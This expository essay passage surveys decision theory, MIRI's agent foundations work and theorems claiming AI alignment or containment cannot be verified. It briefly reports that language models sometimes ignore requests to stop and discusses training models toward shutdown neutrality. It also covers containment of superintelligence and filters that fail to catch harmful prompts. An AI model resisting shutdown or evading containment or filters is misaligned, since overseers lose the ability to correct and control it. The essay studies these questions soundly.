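Causal decision theorists, who say we should choose the act with the best effects, still take both boxes, because the predictor has left and nothing you do now can change what is in box B. If the chance that box B is full is p, taking only that box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. The arithmetic in both calculations is correct, but they differ over whether p should change when you imagine choosing differently.

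Evidential decision theorists choose the act that would be the best news, so they take one box. But this rule does badly in a second puzzle, in which smoking doesn't cause cancer but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Someone who would enjoy smoking should smoke, since giving it up won't remove the lesion. An evidential theorist refuses, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion.

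Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a rule that gets the better result in both cases. An agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best consequences. Two working calculators will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, the predictor has a fairly accurate model of how you decide, so when you imagine your function returning "one box", you should imagine that her model returned it too. The lesion contains no model of you, so the chance of cancer stays the same whatever you imagine choosing.

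| Decision theory | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Takes both boxes | Smokes |
| Evidential | Takes one box | Refuses |
| Functional | Takes one box | Smokes |

Causal theorists' standard reply, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher James Joyce, is that Newcomb's problem simply rewards irrational people. One could just as easily invent a predictor who pays everyone who picks the alphabetically first option, but that wouldn't make alphabetical order a good basis for decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone who will predictably take one box, however they reach that decision, and that this option is open to everybody. They also point out that before the prediction is made, a causal theorist would gladly sign a binding promise to take one box, but would see no benefit in promising not to smoke.

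A causal decision theorist can accept all this and still say that, once the boxes are on the table, taking both is the rational act. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether "rational" describes an act or a way of deciding. The way of deciding matters more to someone designing an AI system, because the designer chooses it before anyone makes predictions about the system.

The choice of decision theory matters in cases of blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer can do $1,000,000 of damage but makes a threat only when she predicts that the victim will pay $1,000 to stop it. Causal and evidential agents pay, so she threatens them. A functional agent refuses, so an accurate blackmailer leaves it alone. If she wrongly threatens such an agent 0.09% of the time, refusing costs it $900 on average, which is less than paying. If the error rate were above 0.1%, the functional agent would pay too.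 Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to face many problems of this kind, since programs are easier to copy and predict than people.

Functional decision theory has a major gap, which its developers acknowledge. To use it, an agent needs to know what else would be different if its function had a different output, and nobody has a general method for working that out. This is closely related to the problem of the $5 and the $10. The philosopher William MacAskill objected in 2019 that the line between a predictor and a lesion is also unclear, since a predictor might do well just by noticing that Scots tend to take one box, without modelling anyone's reasoning. Drawing the line would be even stranger for language models. Two copies of the same model in different conversations run the same weights on different inputs, and applying the theory would require deciding whether, or how far, their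 decisions count as one.

### The dispute over isolation

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had outside academics and its own advisers review several of MIRI's papers. It had strong reservations about the research and compared the output to what an unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, but still gave MIRI $500,000. The reviewed papers came before logical induction, and in 2017 a very favourable review of that result helped persuade Open Philanthropy to give another $3.75 million.

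In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, said he doubted that a complete theory of ideal reasoning would usefully describe the advanced systems people actually built. He also noted that few AI researchers had become strong supporters of the agent foundations work. He found it more promising to train AI systems to learn reasoning from people.

In "Realism about rationality" (2018), Richard Ngo questioned the belief that intelligence has a simple, exact theory. He thought intelligence was more like biological fitness than momentum. Physicists can define momentum in one line, while fitness, though useful to biologists, depends on a great many details of an organism's body and surroundings.

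Soares answered such doubts by saying that better concepts should help with many failures, including some nobody had foreseen. In 2018, Yudkowsky turned Soares's story about aeroplanes without calculus into a dialogue about rockets. In it, a mathematician is working out how fast to fire a cannonball from a mountaintop so that it circles the Earth for ever. Her critic objects that no one plans to reach the moon by cannon. She replies that people who can't understand the cannonball aren't ready to plan any route to the moon.

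This is a good defence of simplified problems, but it depends on hindsight. We know the cannonball was the right simplification because Newton's theory also fitted the observed motions of the planets and the moon. MIRI had no comparable observations of agents to check its theories against, which is the main point of the later criticism.

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) describes this research as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. He wants to understand agents in the real world, whereas mathematicians may study any axioms they like. But he doesn't test theories as scientists do. He spends his time reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and can hardly imagine an experiment that would help. He compares being asked about experiments to being asked why he hasn't "soldered up a prototype". He thinks people already have enough information about agents and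 lack only understanding. He is still working out which mathematical objects to study.

An anonymous critic replied that most elegant mathematics never has any practical use, and that only observation can show which theories are exceptions. Altair may have no superintelligence to examine, the critic argued, but he can examine people and language models. The critic questioned why a theory of agency that applies to neither should be expected to apply to the first dangerous AI system. The critic also quoted an earlier exchange in which a reader had defended simple theories. The reader said that people who insisted planets moved in perfect circles were wrong, but were closer to a real theory than people who thought the heavens were too complicated for one. Ngo had answered that this works for planets, but that somebody studying what makes people happy could spend years on elegant equations with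 unjustified assumptions while experimenters made progress.

Another reader pointed to relativity, information theory and Turing machines, all of which owed much to pure thought. The critic answered that such ideas lasted because people later checked them against reality. Altair had claimed that Turing studied computation to build better computers, but two readers doubted this, and one recalled from a biography that Turing was trying to settle a purely mathematical question. Altair acknowledged that he wasn't very confident. If those readers are right, the example slightly supports the theorists' case, because Turing's work became useful even though he wasn't trying to build better computers. But computation may be unusually easy to define. A more sympathetic reader suggested that agency might be more like the behaviour of complex systems, where theorists can prove some neat results but have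 to simulate or observe the rest.

Altair says he worries constantly about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he will apply a theory once he has one. After more than three years he still had none, and he wouldn't be surprised to need several more. It would be unfair to demand tests of an unfinished theory, but without them outsiders can't tell slow progress from no progress. In the same discussion, Ngo wrote that he now roughly accepts the view he criticised in 2018.

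Defenders also argue that experiments on today's models may mislead us about stronger ones. Soares warned in 2022 that an AI system's abilities might suddenly start to work far outside its training while its good behaviour did not. Altair argues that existing models don't yet display what he wants to understand. These are reasons to distrust a reassuring experiment, but they don't make an untested theory more reliable, because its assumptions also have to hold for the stronger system. Altair's argument is also weaker now that language models carry out long tasks on their own and sometimes ignore a request to stop.

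Experiments can clearly inform some of this theory. Cole Wyeth, another participant in the discussion, had predicted that language models would be fairly good, without extra training, at guessing sequences drawn from the weighting of programs used in AIXI. Apparently they are, though Wyeth calls the connection very loose. Thornley and colleagues went further and trained small language models to be neutral about shutdown. One of the models seems to have learned something cruder than neutrality, and a proof would not have revealed this.

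### Writing a goal in mathematics

Some theorists hope that formal theory can provide a goal for an AI system as well as clearer concepts. In formal-goal alignment, researchers would write down a mathematical goal that has good results however hard an AI system pursues it, and then build a system that pursues exactly that goal. Paul Christiano sketched such a goal in 2012, based on what a person would conclude after unlimited time to think in a simulated environment.

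Tamsin Leake, who founded a small research group called Orthogonal in 2023, proposed a version based on two computer files. A researcher receives a file containing a question and later saves another containing an answer. The formal goal identifies both files within a mathematical description of the universe. It then refers to what the second file would have contained if the first had held a different question, such as what the AI system should do. The system has to estimate that answer and act on it. The system wouldn't need a definition of harm, and a more intelligent one would make better estimates.

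The proposal depends on solving several of MIRI's unsolved problems. Someone would have to specify exactly which part of the universe counts as the file and what "would have contained" means. The system would need a practical way to reason about a calculation it couldn't finish, a problem logical induction is meant to address. Someone would also have to build a system that pursues a written goal, which the usual ways of training language models don't produce. Even then, the outcome would depend on the judgement of one researcher answering an extraordinary question in limited time. The plan is useful mainly because it shows what a complete formal solution would have to include.

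### Why MIRI stopped

By 2017 MIRI had moved its main effort to new and mostly unpublished research. The aim was to find a practical basis for AI that people could align, without the usual methods for training neural networks. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes Soares as saying the project had "largely failed". He was unsure whether to blame the researchers' execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI gave up the project partly because he thought it was moving too slowly to be ready before human-level AI.

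Agent foundations research continued on a smaller scale, and this was not a verdict on it. The same update includes praise for two theories that directly address Emmy's problems. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a way of describing a situation without first fixing where the agent ends and its environment begins. Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the agent can consider.

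The larger change came in 2023, when MIRI gave priority to policy and communication, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Explaining the change in early 2024, MIRI's leaders said they thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that little progress had been made relative to what was needed, including at MIRI. ChatGPT had also made politicians and the public more willing to discuss the risk of extinction.

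The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this work would produce significant results soon enough. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of a job for just over a month and had not yet found a grant.

The decision to stop doesn't refute any theorem, and the stated reason for it was time. Still, after eleven years the programme's sponsors couldn't point to a result that had made a working AI system safer. One reader of the 2024 announcement thought they had given up too early. The reader estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. Late nineteenth-century physicists also spent decades looking for the ether, until Einstein showed that they had been using the wrong concepts.

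Small groups and independent researchers now carry on the work. Altair's 2025 list of people in the field includes Garrabrant, Demski, Ngo, John Wentworth and Alex Turner, and Kosoy continues to develop a theory of agents based on the mathematics of learning. ARC and Resolution were also doing alignment theory in 2026, but they concentrated on trained networks and training methods.

### What AI mathematicians change

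*Logical Induction* opens with the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something mathematicians believed without a proof. Alpöge and Claude have since proved it. If MIRI abandoned agent foundations mainly for lack of time, it should reconsider now that AI systems can do mathematics at this level. One reader of MIRI's 2024 announcement had hoped that AI would become able to help with the research, and wanted the field to be ready when it did.

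Proofs take up much of a theorist's time. *Logical Induction* is more than 120 pages long, and most of it consists of proofs and the definitions they need. An AI system could now write or check much of this material far more quickly, as Resolution's agents did for a theorem in algebraic geometry.

Garrabrant and colleagues write that in their field "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution." The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, has had an exact statement since 1859, so mathematicians know what would count as proving it. In 2020 MIRI likewise observed that progress is often held up because researchers are looking at a problem in the wrong way or lack a simple formalism for testing their intuitions. A better theorem prover doesn't directly solve either problem.

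An AI system could help indirectly, because theorists reject many definitions after deriving something absurd from them. When someone proposes a new account of what would happen if an agent acted differently, the system could look for cases in which an agent using that account takes $5 when it could take $10. If it finds one within an hour, the theorist can move on to the next idea the same day. Theorists could also give the system a list of wanted properties, like the twelve for logical induction, and ask it for a definition that has them all. That might considerably shorten work that would otherwise take years.

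People would still have to choose the list and recognise the absurd results. This is easy when an agent prefers $5 to $10, but much harder with a definition of manipulation, because people disagree about the test cases. A definition could also meet every item on the list and still describe nothing that anyone will ever build. Finding that out requires experiments on trained models, which AI systems can also help to run.

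## Proofs that alignment cannot be verified in general

Some researchers instead use theorems to argue that nobody will ever be able to verify that a sufficiently general AI system is safe. If that is true in the sense their papers' titles suggest, much of the work described so far has an impossible goal. Most of these results derive from an argument that Alan Turing published in the 1930s, which is short enough to give in full.

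### The halting argument

Some programs finish and others run forever. Suppose a program H could always correctly determine whether any program would finish on any input. We could then write a program D that takes another program's code and uses H to predict whether that program would finish when given its own code. D then runs forever if H predicts that the program would finish, and stops otherwise. When D is given its own code, it does the opposite of what H predicts D will do, so H is wrong about D and can't exist as we supposed.

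Suppose next that a verifier V could decide whether any program is safe. Take any program P that only calculates and has no contact with the outside world, and build a program Q that does two things:

1. Run P.
2. If P finishes, delete a hospital's records.

If P finishes, Q is unsafe. If P runs forever, Q never reaches the second step, so it is safe. We could therefore find out whether P finishes by running V on Q. Since this works for any P, we could use V to build H, which is impossible. So V can't exist either.

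Faster computers wouldn't help. A better definition of "unsafe" wouldn't help either, because the argument works with any harmful act in step 2. Henry Gordon Rice generalised the argument in the 1950s. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. This applies to properties as different as "never deletes hospital records" and "always answers politely". The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than 1,000 lines.

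### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this argument to AI. It divides containment into two tasks: deciding whether running a program would harm people, and blocking the program if it would. The halting argument rules out a general method for the first task. To apply this result to a superintelligence, the researchers assume that it could simulate any other program, and that the state of the world it responds to could include any program as input. They conclude that "total containment is, in principle, impossible".

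Within weeks, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The reply points out that the theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, whereas engineers study particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. The seL4 kernel is a more impressive example because it has been verified even though it is written in C, a language in which people can also write unpredictable programs.

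Alfonseca and colleagues used the busy beaver problem to show how hard such questions are, but it now also supports the point that a problem with no general solution can be solved in particular cases. A busy beaver is the simple machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all machines with a given number of internal states. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 five-state machines had resisted analysis. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a machine-checked proof, even though no single method can do this for every number of states.

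Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of the reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but doubt that anyone could so restrict a system meant to deal with epidemics or poverty. CSER answers that even a very capable AI system needn't run arbitrary programs, just as people could in principle carry out any program with pencil and paper but have reasons for what they choose to work on.

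This answer is weaker than it was in 2021, because AI agents now constantly write and run code, some of it from strangers. But the people in charge can still isolate every program from anything important and give it a time limit. They can easily find out whether a program finishes within a minute by running it for a minute.

### Verifiers that may answer "unknown"

The halting argument applies only to a verifier that always gives a verdict and is never wrong. If the verifier may also answer "unknown", it is easy to build one that is never wrong. It could search for a proof of safety for an hour, then answer "safe" if it finds one and "unknown" if it doesn't. The DNA synthesiser in the guaranteed safe AI proposal treats orders in much the same way.

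However, such a verifier rejects some safe programs. It might reject only a few unusual programs or nearly every useful one, and Rice's theorem does not determine which. People can find out only by trying to build useful systems that come with proofs. So far they have succeeded with kernels and software libraries but not with large language models.

One pass through a language model takes a fixed number of steps, so verifying it is a decidable problem. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, as it is for smaller networks. Undecidability matters for an agent that can loop, store notes and run code without any fixed limit.

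Alfonseca and colleagues also allow for approximate answers, but write that people would at best have to accept an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. They point out nobody has proved that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war, yet people reasonably use their phones. They aren't sure the same confidence would be reasonable for a superintelligence. CSER doesn't claim it would be, and accepts that a program can be predictable in principle and still have dangerous, unforeseen consequences.

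### A question that a truthful system can't answer

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be at once safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI). They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI if it has at least some chance of solving every problem to which a human has a provably correct solution. The result holds even when the system is allowed to answer "don't know".

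The simplest version of the proof uses a system A that judges whether programs always finish. We write a program G that runs A on the question of whether G always finishes. If A answers yes, G runs forever, and otherwise G stops at once. A yes would therefore be false, so a safe A never gives that answer, and G always finishes. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can prove that G finishes, but A itself can never answer yes. Developers could train a new version of A to answer correctly about G, but the same method would produce another program that the new version can't judge correctly.

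People can face a similar problem. Suppose we ask a perfectly truthful woman, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" Either answer would be false, so she has to stay silent. Everyone else then knows that the right answer was no. By the standard in the theorem, she isn't generally intelligent, because other people can solve a problem that she can't. Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior.

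Two variants are closer to practice. In one, people can prove in a few lines that a certain program won't stop within T steps, but A needs nearly T steps to reach the same conclusion. If T is a trillion, A must run for almost a trillion steps or answer "don't know". The other variant only requires A's probabilities to be within 0.25 of the true values. Even then, A never gives a verdict on some program that stops with a probability of at least 99%.

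The mathematics is right, but how much it matters depends almost entirely on the definitions. A system counts as "safe" here if it makes no false claims, regardless of harm, so a system that answers every question with "don't know" is safe, and so is one that gives accurate instructions for making nerve gas. The definition of AGI is so strict that failing one puzzle disqualifies a system, yet most people would call a system an AGI if it could solve every problem except puzzles about its own answers. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that real deployments could rely on looser definitions. They also suggest, more speculatively, that general-purpose systems might encounter problems about themselves in practice.

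### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) sets out what it calls five independent "pillars of impossibility". It defines a system as perfectly safe if it does no harm on any possible input, as measured by a given harm function.

The most solid of the five results is about checking whether a system is safe. Take a logical formula with m true-or-false variables, and build a system that acts safely on settings that make the formula true and unsafely on the rest. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ settings. No known algorithm can check this quickly for every formula, so no known algorithm can quickly verify perfect safety for every system. Katz and colleagues had proved a very similar result about ReLU networks in 2017.

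Yao's proof also covers error rates below 2⁻ᵐ, because a single bad setting out of 2ᵐ already produces an error rate that high. Yao then argues that a realistic requirement, such as one failure in a billion, falls within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system, but the theorem doesn't support this. For m = 30, the limit is about one in a billion, but a computer can try all billion settings. For m = 300, trying every setting is impossible, but the theorem covers only error rates below about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. Three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate was below one in a billion.

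Random tests wouldn't protect against an attacker who searches for an input on which the system fails, and Yao reasonably argues that a capable AI system might do the same. If either might search for failures, the error rate on random inputs is the wrong measure of safety.

Yao's argument also relies on the claim that safe networks have measure zero, which means that a network with randomly chosen weights would have zero probability of being safe. The proof is wrong. Yao gives each network a safety margin that changes smoothly with its weights, and calls the network safe if the margin is at least ε. If a network's margin is above ε, then every network with nearly the same weights is also safe, and together these networks fill a region with positive volume. Yao instead asserts that some arbitrarily small change in the weights would always push the margin below ε. The paper's simulation also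 fits badly with the claim. About 186 of 50,000 random policies met a looser standard, a hazard rate below 1%. Yao also assumes as an axiom that safe networks are this rare in a further theorem, which states that training will almost never reach one.

Yao also counts functions. Four yes-or-no inputs give 16 possible situations and 65,536 functions that assign a yes-or-no answer to each situation. Yao assumes that exactly one of these functions is safe, which makes safety look hopeless. If only one of the 16 situations had a forbidden answer, half of the functions would be safe.

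The paper opens with an informal argument that is more interesting than some of its theorems. People use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for behaving well, but to teach a system those rules they would need examples that cover all of them. This fairly describes why specifications for open-ended problems have gaps. However, networks often generalise well from incomplete examples, so the argument is much stronger against perfect safety than against safety good enough to be useful.

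### Systems that change themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses the broadest definition of an alignment property, which is any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others don't. Rice's theorem then immediately rules out a universal verifier. The paper adds results about finite machines and self-modifying systems.

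The part about finite machines is partly a reply to Melo and colleagues, who proposed in 2025 that people build AI only from programs guaranteed to halt. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that checking any one finite system is possible in principle, though it may take enormous resources. But a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 shows that no algorithm can decide whether a statement holds in every finite structure, so no algorithm could certify a system's safety on all possible finite hardware. Gumbau Mezquita argues that certifying a system only for the hardware its developers own may not be enough, because a system able to rewrite itself may soon become something that nobody has checked.

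The main theorem about self-modification covers a broad class of rules by which programs might change. For each rule, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next change will preserve a given property. Gumbau Mezquita infers that we can certify that a system will stay safe only if its behaviour eventually stops changing.

That doesn't follow. Suppose we call a program aligned if it always gives an answer and the answer is never 100, and suppose each modification adds 1 to all of a program's answers. A program that always answers 99 is aligned now but won't be after its next modification. The theorem applies to this rule, so no algorithm can decide for every starting program whether it will stay aligned. But a program that always answers 101 will go on to answer 102, then 103, and so on, so we can prove that it will stay aligned even though its behaviour never stops changing.

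Developers could similarly let a system make only those changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita describes this kind of scheme, called proof-carrying code, as a trade-off in which checking stays fast but the system can't make a change whose proof would be too long, even if the change is safe. Allowing the answer "unknown" has the same drawback.

Another of the paper's theorems shows a limit of testing. If a verifier checks only finitely many of a system's answers at each stage, some system will behave well on exactly those answers, misbehave elsewhere, and pass every time. But proofs, like the one about the 64-byte buffer, don't have to sample answers.

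Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a supervisor able to audit an AGI must itself be an AGI, so methods such as debate only create a new system to verify. This overlooks that checking an argument can be much easier than finding one, as when Rocq's small core checked Claude's proofs. Gumbau Mezquita grants that none of the theorems shows that self-modifying systems are unsafe, and that whether a particular system will fail is an empirical question.

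### The specification gap in impossibility theorems

Großmann relies on Alfonseca and colleagues, Yao and others, and adds no new theorem. He argues that alignment should mean meeting a target that people set in advance, so a bad outcome doesn't by itself prove misalignment. He also argues that nobody can guarantee alignment in this sense "across open-ended deployment conditions", though a guarantee may be possible for narrow tasks.

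He also cites a result about the filters that companies place around language models. Sarah Ball and colleagues, including RESI co-founder Shafi Goldwasser, constructed models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Like the halting argument, this shows that for some systems no checker of a certain kind works, but it doesn't show that the systems people use are among them.

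The last argument in Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* doesn't depend on computability. Many AI systems together may cause harm even if each one meets its target. For example, AI agents could send a public office so many legitimate applications that it can no longer function. A proof about one agent wouldn't rule this out. Großmann concludes that AI safety needs continual monitoring and adjustment because no single certificate can establish that AI is safe, which is much easier to accept than the claim in his title.

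Most of these papers have a similar mismatch between title and theorem, which is a kind of specification gap. A reader of *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* probably wants to know whether people could build a powerful AI system and keep it contained, but the theorem is about a checker that has to work on every possible program.

Unlike the guarantees they are used against, the results based on Rice's theorem hold for any exact definition of safe behaviour, so nobody has to define harm before using them. Their limitation is in what they count as a verifier and as an AI system. Panigrahy and Sharan's result, by contrast, depends on particular definitions of safety and intelligence, and Yao's count assumes that only one way of behaving is safe.

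The halting argument is a strong warning only if all its simplifications favour the verifier. Some do, since it allows unlimited time and assumes a perfect definition of harm. But it also requires the verifier to judge every program, including those written to defeat it. No developer needs that, so we can infer little from the verifier's failure about the easier job of checking one system designed to be checked.

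### Inferring values from behaviour

An impossibility result about human values meets this standard better. Developers could have an AI system work out what people want by watching what they do, instead of writing it down for the system. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even a system that already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, and how the environment responds, can't determine what the person wants.

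They describe a person by a reward function R, which records how good each action is for the person in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's mistakes and biases. The system knows only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Now let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

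If p is perfectly rational, −p is perfectly anti-rational and always does what is worst according to its own reward. A rational person with reward R and an anti-rational person with reward −R therefore behave identically. The table shows three explanations of someone who always chooses tea over coffee.

| Explanation | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How the person chooses | To help, bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
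| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the better drink | Tea |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the worse drink | Coffee |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Picks tea whatever it is worth | Either |

Any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose the right planner. So whatever the system does to help, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the anti-rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In any reasonable programming language, two minus signs add almost nothing to that length, so the rational and anti-rational explanations are about equally simple. The indifferent explanation is probably simpler than the true one, because a true account of a person would have to include every bias, down to why an irrelevant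 number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim about the indifferent explanation is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments.

Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers are behaviour too. We have to assume that people mostly mean what they say and mostly try to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and compare their result to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. They see "no reason for despair", since people constantly judge what others want and often agree, which suggests people share such assumptions. They hope a few assumptions and enough data would be sufficient to infer what people want.

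Reinforcement learning from human feedback already depends on an assumption of this kind, that people tend to prefer the answer with the higher score. If we reversed the sign of every score and assumed that people tend to prefer the lower one, the model would fit their choices equally well. Choosing between those two assumptions is easy, but other cases are harder. When someone who has sworn to give up smoking buys cigarettes, the purchase may show what they really want, or it may be a lapse they would like help to avoid. Both readings fit everything the person does, so the system's designer has to choose between them.
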